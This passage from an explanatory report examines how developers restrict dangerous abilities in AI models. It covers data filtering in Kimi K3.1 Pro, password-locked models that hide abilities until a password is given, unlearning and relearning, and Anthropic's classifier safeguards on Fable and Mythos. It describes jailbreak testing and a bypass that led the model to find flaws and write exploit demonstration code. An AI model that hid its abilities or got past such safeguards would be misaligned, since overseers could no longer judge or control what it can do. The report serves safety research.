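The test could have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple. They also did not try to teach the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The team did not give the competing open-weight models the same dangerous training, which probably made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provided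 some outside evidence.

If developers compare each new model only with those already available, they can justify each release as only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the models can still become very dangerous over time. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

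OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model seemed tolerable even without refusals. A year later, it would be hard to say the same of GLM-5.3, because of its ability to build cyberattacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56.

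According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai took some precautions. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A delay like this can give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't stop people from removing the refusals once the weights are public.

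## Abilities hidden, unlearned or never taught: Kimi K3.1 Pro and the experiments behind it

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders some time but left GLM-5.3 just as good at hacking. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, tried to reduce its model's hacking ability by leaving material about cyberattacks out of part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It launched the model in its own apps in October 2026 and put the weights online on 4 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, so the model is one of the largest that anyone can download.

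Removing a model's refusals is useful only if the model still has the ability they block. If it doesn't, users have to teach it that ability, which is normally much more work. Owners of some AMD cards could use the program CUINFO to check whether firmware or a laser cut had disabled their shaders. Researchers have to infer whether a model still has an ability from how it behaves after further training.

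### What Moonshot left out

Maier (2026) explains Moonshot's reasoning in detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, and traced the skill to two sources. One was security material scattered through the data for mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. The other was a group of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming. Maier says nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but that description is generous because the training included security tasks.

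Both stages come after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company had released in July. Moonshot left hacking out of the later training, but K3 had probably learned about it in pretraining, and that knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot trained a second version in the same way but without it. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the company's own test. It uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. To pass, it has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing and retrieve a hidden string. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases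 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of Kimi K3 and a competing open-weight model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference. All four scores match whole numbers out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the filtered model completed two fewer tasks, which could easily be luck. Removing relevant training material should have some effect, so the loss may well be real, but the exact figure of 9.5 percentage points isn't very reliable.

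Even with the hacking material removed, further training raised the score by almost 48 points over Kimi K3's, far too much to be luck. The unfiltered version gained 57 points, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open models help defenders, who can use them, for example, to check old software that rarely gets a security review. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by a similar comparison with existing models, and the same objection about gradually rising risk applies.

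### How good at hacking the Kimi models are

The outside testing firm Artificial Analysis also recorded large gains, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on a hacking test called CyberGym-E2E-AA rose from 58 to 95 percent, and the score on the firm's broader Cyber Index rose from 41 to 64 percent. On that index K3.1 Pro finished ahead of DeepSeek's model, which scored 57, although Moonshot's own test had put K3.1 Pro slightly behind. The results show that the filtered model is very good at hacking, but they can't show what the filtering achieved because Artificial Analysis had no unfiltered version to compare.

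The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking.

That 32 percent is close to K3's score on Moonshot's test only by coincidence, and a score on one test can't be converted into a score on the other. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. On ExploitBench, K3 never got as far as running its own code, which the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Moonshot's test counts an attempt as a pass only if the model gets that far, but it used different software and gave the model a hint.

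The institutes also let K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot therefore started from a model that could already carry out some attacks and would do so on request.

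### Whether retraining would undo the filtering

When Antipov wrote, ten days before the weights came out, it was unclear how hard the lost ability would be to restore, and Moonshot had offered no outside evidence that the change would last. Nobody appears to have published a test of this by early December.

Retraining would probably work. The unfiltered version, which has the same design, learned the missing part from material that Moonshot already had, and other people have security data too. But few people could afford to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the retrained model would complete only about two more tasks in 21.

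A leak would be simpler. Moonshot presumably still has the unfiltered version, and Nvidia once released its own unrestricted driver by accident.

### Abilities that appear only with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and two colleagues built models in which they knew an ability was present but hidden. They wanted to find out whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model did not show. The models are small and old by today's standards, with about 7 billion weights, but the design is still useful because it removes any doubt about what the training uncovered.

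The paper distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical requests. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers, even if nobody has found that prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a fair test of whether a model knows French could ask it to answer as a professional translator, but could not include a French-English dictionary in the prompt.

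The team used four realistic tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. They trained each model to give its best answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model, so anyone without the password would have thought the locked model was weak.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a whole program contains much more information than a single answer letter.

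Training on one subject also unlocked others. A model trained on good answers to one type of mathematics problem usually recovered on the other types. This was still largely true when each subject had its own password, although those locks were less secure to begin with. The models had apparently learned to answer badly in general, and training on a few good answers was enough to undo this. Refusal training may be fragile for a similar reason.

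The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning the locked model on a mediocre model's answers made it better than the mediocre model, but often left it well short of its real ability, however many examples were used. People who can't do a task well themselves may therefore fail to bring out a model's full skill by training it on their own answers.

They may still succeed if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code errors. This worked much less well on mathematics. The weak model that the locked one imitated hardly ever solved a problem, so training had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

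A lock might be superficial simply because it was added at the end of training, so the team also trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, that had the lock from the start. These models learned to apply a chain of simple functions to a row of numbers, but to skip half of the functions without the password. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had acquired the lock later, though the number was still small.

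These results can't show how every hidden ability behaves. The researchers had specially trained their models to do the locked tasks well, so the ability may have been unusually easy to recover. They also didn't try to build a lock that would resist retraining. But the experiment does provide a way to check a developer's claim to have deleted an ability. If the ability returns after a handful of examples, it was almost certainly never deleted.

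### Unlearning and the problem of relearning

Unlearning is supposed to go further than a lock by removing the knowledge itself, but this is hard to test. If researchers retrain an unlearned model on the missing facts and it then answers correctly, they may have uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again. Greenblatt and colleagues cite this ambiguity as a reason for building their own locks.

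In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that were supposed to be gone, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first group. Much of the supposedly removed knowledge came back. Since the retraining had not included those answers, the models must have kept them. The result is old for this field, but newer experiments with a different method support it.

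The newer experiments come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about data filtering. For comparison, the team also tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods available for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it handles a forbidden subject, in this case a set of biology facts, and to handle everything else as before.

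The team then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to those facts, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The articles could not have taught the models the missing biology, so the models must still have had the knowledge, and the fine-tuning had only disrupted whatever was blocking it.

*Deep Ignorance* opens with an argument from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fits this result. They held that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which creates the illusion that the abilities themselves have changed.

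One way to get rid of suppressed knowledge is distillation, in which a new model learns by copying an existing model's answers. Knowledge that never appears in those answers is unlikely to reach the new model. Intel did something comparable with the 486SX when it stopped disabling the coprocessor and made a new die without one. Like a new die, distillation adds an expense, because the developer has to pay for a second round of training.

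Lee and colleagues tried distillation in 2025 with promising results, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the models had at most 500 million weights and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps. Tests this small show that the idea can work, but they don't justify recommending it for a model thousands of times larger.

### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues took a more direct approach. To keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, they trained models on text that didn't cover the subject. For safety, they tested the models with WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts from nearby fields. They assumed that a model ignorant of those facts would also lack the dangerous ones.

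The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest to identify those that were really about the unwanted subject. Running the word search first kept the computing needed for filtering below 1 percent of that needed for training. The team also built a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

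The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Some were trained on the filtered data and one on all of it. Apart from the missing biology, the filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This was a much better trade-off than TAR or VAA achieved.

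It was difficult to measure how little the models knew. Always picking the longest answer on the original WMDP-Bio questions would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test that scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test.

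In the main experiment, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers about the subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and the team estimates that filtering improved on defences added after training by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge, as would be expected if the knowledge were truly absent.

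Each attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, which many companies and universities could easily afford. The attackers used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training. OpenAI, by contrast, had assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss. A model can always learn a subject from enough good material, so filtering the training data can only increase the work an attacker has to do. *Deep Ignorance* shows that undoing the filtering takes much more work than removing a refusal, but it doesn't establish how much work filtering could eventually require.

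Attacks that tampered with the models' internal signals without changing their weights were a partial exception. They were surprisingly effective on the ordinary multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks made the models better at guessing without teaching them any biology.

A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. The team tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though the documents couldn't have taught them correct facts. The documents probably made the models familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them guess. Multiple-choice scores are evidently a rough measure of a model's knowledge, so the favourable results call for caution too.

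### Putting the facts in the prompt

Filtering gave no protection against the much simpler approach of putting the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them in two ways. The "closed-book" version made the model rely on what it had learned in training, while the "open-book" version included the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned.

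Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with how a model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two methods therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on relevant biology papers | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles | No effect | Quickly undid it |
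| Relevant passage in the prompt | Worked | Largely failed |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Worked | Worked |

Combining the two defences improved protection against most single attacks. But no model resisted fine-tuning and open-book questions together, presumably because fine-tuning disabled circuit breaking and the passage then supplied the facts.

How much this matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could find it with the same tool, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining dozens of papers, because a beginner may not know what to look for or understand what they find.

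The weakness could even be useful in a hosted model. The paper suggests that a provider could train one model without the sensitive facts and connect it to a database of them only for customers it trusts. The provider would then control access to the facts without relying on the model to withhold them. This is impossible with open weights, because users can give the model any document they like.

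### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance* but had only a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that the biology test required knowledge of facts, whereas Moonshot's test required a skill. A specific fact about a virus appears in a limited number of documents, and a model trained on none of them can't easily work it out. A developer can therefore keep a model from learning the fact by finding and removing most of those documents.

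Writing an exploit depends far more on general ability. The model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it goes wrong, write a program, run it, work out why it failed and try again. Ordinary programming teaches all these skills, so Moonshot could not leave them out, just as Nvidia could not fuse off the circuits that games shared with mining. K3.1 Pro received no security tasks in its reinforcement learning, yet it solved far more of Moonshot's tests than K3 had. Some knowledge of hacking techniques no doubt helps, which would explain why the unfiltered version did slightly better still. An attacker can use the prompt to supply the facts that matter most in a particular attack, such as the target's source code, as Moonshot did in its test.

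The two cases also differ in other ways that could explain the results. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot filtered only the data used after pretraining. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and it started from a model that could already exploit some flaws. Moonshot may also have missed much of the security material. A fairer comparison would use a large programming model whose developer had filtered security material out of the pretraining data too. Such a model might do noticeably worse than K3.1 Pro, although its general skill would probably still make it fairly capable at security tasks.

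Biology, too, depends on more than facts. WMDP-Bio tests what a model can recall, and O'Brien and colleagues say it does not measure whether a model could help with a real biological threat, which may also require using software tools or interpreting images. If such help comes to depend more on general reasoning than on recall, filtering will protect less than the test scores suggest. It may still be worth doing, because it takes few resources and seems not to harm the model's other abilities.

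Moonshot could have filtered more strictly for hacking by also removing material on debugging, low-level programming and how software fails. That would probably have made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, but it would also have made it worse at programming, which is one of the main uses Moonshot advertises.

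## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one hosted model with two sets of safeguards

Before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had to decide how much the model would learn about hacking, and that decision applied to everyone who downloaded it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so it can leave a dangerous skill in a model and decide request by request who may use it. Since June 2026 it has sold its most capable model under two names. Claude Fable is available to the public, with strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, for organisations Anthropic has vetted.

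AMD also sold one die as two products, but it charged more for the better one. Fable and Mythos cost the same, and both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Nobody can get Mythos by paying extra, so price discrimination can't be the reason for the restriction. The owner of an HD 6950 also had all 1,536 shaders at home, whereas a Fable user receives only the model's answers.

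In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic then considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release, and that it released a public version less than three months later.

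### How Fable handles a request

The launch version, Fable 5, worked as follows:

1. Classifiers check each request for signs of three things: cybersecurity work, biology or chemistry, and distillation, which here means copying Fable's answers to train another model. They also look for attempts at jailbreaking.
2. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable answers. They check its answer too.
3. If they flag something, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.
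4. Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

Fable also has refusal training, which is harder to remove than it was from gpt-oss, because users don't have Fable's weights and so can't retrain or edit them.

The classifiers have to identify what a user is trying to do, as Nvidia's mining limiter did, but across a far wider range of activities. A company looking for flaws in its own software may send the same request as a criminal trying to break in. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into the clearly harmless, the probably harmless, the ambiguous and the clearly harmful. Fable's classifiers are meant to block all but the first group. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks a "safety margin", which it made much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

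The margin also makes some bypasses less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers gets answers only to requests that Anthropic thought were probably harmless. Other bypasses get dangerous help from the model, either of one kind (a narrow harmful jailbreak) or across a whole class (a universal jailbreak).

Anthropic can change which requests Fable's classifier blocks without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic did so in August. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and block. They used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. AMD could not have changed the lock on an HD 6950 this way after someone bought the card.

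### From version 5 to version 5.2

Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Fable and Mythos were still one model, but several of the arrangements around it had changed.

| | Version 5, June 2026 | Version 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cybersecurity requests go to | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Flagged biology requests go to | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Who can use Mythos | Project Glasswing members, with a few biology researchers to follow | Organisations accepted by a cybersecurity or life sciences verification programme |
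| Storage of exchanges | 30 days for everyone | 30 days by default, with exceptions for some business customers |
| Price per million tokens sent and written | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |

The biggest change was to vetted access. In June, Anthropic mostly gave Mythos to partners it already worked with, but in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply. Some safeguards may remain after vetting. Under the June plan, biology researchers would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones.

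Flagged requests still go to old models, even though Anthropic now has the much better Opus 5.5. The scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* suggest why. On one of the company's hacking tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent, compared with 76.3 for Mythos 5.2 and 61.7 for the previous Mythos, which only a small set of vetted organisations could use. A fallback to an unprotected Opus 5.5 would have given the public more hacking ability than Anthropic had recently reserved for vetted partners. As ordinary models improve, more of them need the same restrictions, and Anthropic has also brought Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 into its cybersecurity verification programme.

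The difference in biology may be larger than such scores suggest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's safety report on the new version, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Even so, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved did not produce a workable plan.

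### What testers could and could not do

Anthropic published several test results with the launch of Fable 5. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside partner then sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. That is a good result, but a developer is most likely to have prepared for published techniques, and a patient attacker would send more than one request.

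Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could exchange 400 messages with the model and go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted better than earlier public models. The tasks were mostly simple. Anthropic said only that it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simpler ones.

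The company then offered rewards to outsiders for finding a universal jailbreak, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of testing. This offers limited reassurance, because 1,000 hours is about half a year's work for one person. If every hour had the same chance of success, finding nothing in 1,000 hours would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate higher than about one discovery every 330 hours. Real attackers could easily spend more time than that between them, although some would be less skilled than the people who enter such contests.

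The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short first round of testing, though Anthropic did not say how much. This result is probably the most informative of them, because it suggests that a skilled team might succeed with more time. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a complete universal jailbreak as of 30 June.

Anthropic wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop an attack before anyone used the method on a large scale. Casper and colleagues set a similar goal for tamper resistance in open-weight models, but developers of those models can make attacks harder only before release. Because Anthropic hosts its model, it can also watch an attack in progress, close the account and retrain the classifier.

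How quickly Anthropic needs to react depends on the bypass. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. The shader unlock on the HD 6950 would have scored high on the last two, since anyone could download the file and install it in five minutes.

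### Why Anthropic switched both models off

The first serious dispute over a bypass came three days after the launch. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department, under export controls meant to protect national security, and that it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

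Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

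Anthropic therefore argued that the bypass had given no one a dangerous new ability, and that recalling a model for such a narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. Most of what is public about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose from the order. But Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to repeat, and the government relented.

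On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

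Anthropic withdrew its model from everyone within hours, and when Fable came back, nobody could choose to use the old classifier. No maker of an unlocked graphics card could have done this. When Nvidia withdrew its unrestricted driver in March 2021, miners who had copies kept using it.

The same control also harms honest customers. They lost Fable for nearly three weeks because of a bypass they had no part in, and the organisations using Mythos to protect critical software lost it too. Reber's warning about kill switches in chips applies here, because a single letter to one company cut off everyone who relied on the model.

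### Requests blocked by mistake

Fable's safeguards also inconvenienced people in ordinary use. At launch, Anthropic said that fallback happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with hacking or viruses, so that average is a poor guide to how often fallback affected users who work on either. Security researchers soon complained that the filters reacted to simple tasks such as analysing code, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report flagged harmless requests even more often during routine programming.

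When a classifier looks for something rare, false alarms usually outnumber correct flags. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the classifiers flag 4 percent of all sessions. Of the 400 sessions flagged in every 10,000, at least 399 would be innocent. The true share of malicious sessions is unknown, but it would have to be above 2 percent, or 200 times the rate in this example, for most flagged sessions to be malicious.

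The safeguards restricted biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which can be very similar. Making a live vaccine requires growing a form of the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. In August, Anthropic's revised classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mainly by letting through questions about health and education. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for research or drug development.

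By September, some users were also seeing about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to AI models, told Axios that the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to loosen the filters, as well as a safety reason to keep them tight.

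For most other work, the safeguards reduce performance very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 for Mythos on a test of scientific tasks, and the company attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. TAR and VAA, the defences for open weights, removed much of the model's general ability for every user. A classifier does not change the model and affects only the requests it flags. A weaker model answers those requests, which is usually more helpful than a refusal.

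### Getting in without a bypass

An attacker could also pose as a legitimate user. In its August post, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. They could disguise a request to Fable this way, or apply for Mythos under false pretences. A dishonest employee of an approved organisation, or someone who stole an employee's password, could use Mythos without applying.

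Vetting organisations should be easier than judging the intentions of millions of strangers, and Anthropic can withdraw any organisation's access. But vetting gets harder as the programme grows. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries before opening its programmes to wider applications. Each new organisation helps defenders but adds another place where access could leak.

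Stealing the weights would do far more damage. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos too. The classifiers, vetting and monitoring would stay behind on the servers. The stolen copy would keep only the refusal training, which people have removed cheaply from other models. The thief would still need a lot of expensive hardware to run such a large model, but any copies would be impossible to recall, as with open weights.

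Signature checks still protected Nvidia after the theft of its source code in 2022. Stolen weights have no such protection, so a company that keeps a model hosted depends on its computer security in a way that graphics card makers did not.

Anthropic treated this problem as urgent enough to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company had no credible sign of one coming.

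Anthropic could also make a mistake, as Nvidia did with its mining limit. A wrongly configured server could give ordinary accounts the looser safeguards meant for Mythos. Anthropic could correct that as soon as it noticed, without persuading anyone to install an update, but it could not take back the answers already given. It could also loosen a classifier too far while trying to reduce false alarms. That mistake would be less obvious, because people tend to complain about wrongly blocked requests, but an attacker who gets through has no reason to report it.

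### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a competitor sends a hosted model a very large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't have to steal the model file or ask dangerous questions. The competitor then owns the copy and can release it with weaker safeguards or none. Graphics cards differ in this respect, because the owner of an HD 6950 could not have built an HD 6970 by observing one in use.

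Anthropic alleged in June that it had found large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in "authoritarian countries". The announcement named no company, gave no figures and included no reply from anybody accused, so it offers little basis for judging how much copying took place or how much the copies gained. Anthropic would have a reason to prevent distillation even if it posed no danger to the public, because the resulting models compete with its own.

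The danger is still plausible. The classifiers should keep most explicit help with hacking out of Fable's answers, and so out of the training data for a model that copies Fable, but skills are harder to hold back. A model trained on millions of Fable's ordinary programming answers could become better at hacking, much as K3.1 Pro did, even if none of the requests looked like hacking.

Fable's third classifier is meant to detect this kind of copying and pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so that the copier can learn only from a weaker model's answers. But the individual requests may be ordinary, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across many of them, and a copier can try to hide those patterns by spreading the requests over many accounts. Anthropic has published much less evidence about how well this classifier works than about the one for cybersecurity.

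### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after version 5.2 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that nobody could reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that developers could make them very small with the right choices.

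In August, Anthropic defended launching Fable with an overly broad biology filter, arguing that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. But it has since accepted that kind of delay for its next models.

A more capable model can do more harm with each request that the filter misses, so a filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. The decision therefore doesn't show that the filters on Fable 5.2 had failed. False alarms may also have influenced it. Anthropic could have launched another model with most of biology blocked, but customers had told it over the summer how such blocking affected them.

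## Where a learned model differs from a locked chip

Anthropic can hold back its next model because the weights stay on its servers. A developer that publishes weights is closer to a company that sells graphics cards, since the customer gets the whole restricted product. But engineers design a chip part by part, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training. A model is also a file that anyone can copy. Both differences affect how far the record of unlocked cards applies to models.

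### Abilities that no parts list shows

AMD knew exactly what it was locking on the HD 6950. The die had 1,536 shaders, and firmware could not add more. Owners could raise the clock speed, as they later did on the RX 9070, but only up to the card's power and heat limits. By contrast, a model's developer has to test the model to find out what it can do, and the results depend on how the testing is done.

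How well a model performs depends partly on how much work it is allowed to do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which models could use far more tokens on each task than testers usually allow, with no change to their weights. On 12 hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. The gain was similar on expert-level questions from many academic fields. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, the most the team allowed.

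The gains varied a lot between models and were small on some tests, such as a medical test and a programming test where scores rose by only 0.3 points each. On the academic questions, models gained about 15 points if they were told after each try whether they were right, and 8 if they were not. Hackers usually get this feedback because an attack either works or fails, but someone trying to make a pathogen has a much harder time finding out whether an attempt worked.

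The software around a model can matter as much. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on general office-style tasks with three agent programs, which let a model plan, use tools and correct itself. Changing only the program moved one model's score by 28 points when attempts spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they counted as failures. One of the programs also came with different tools. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the program, but they did not.

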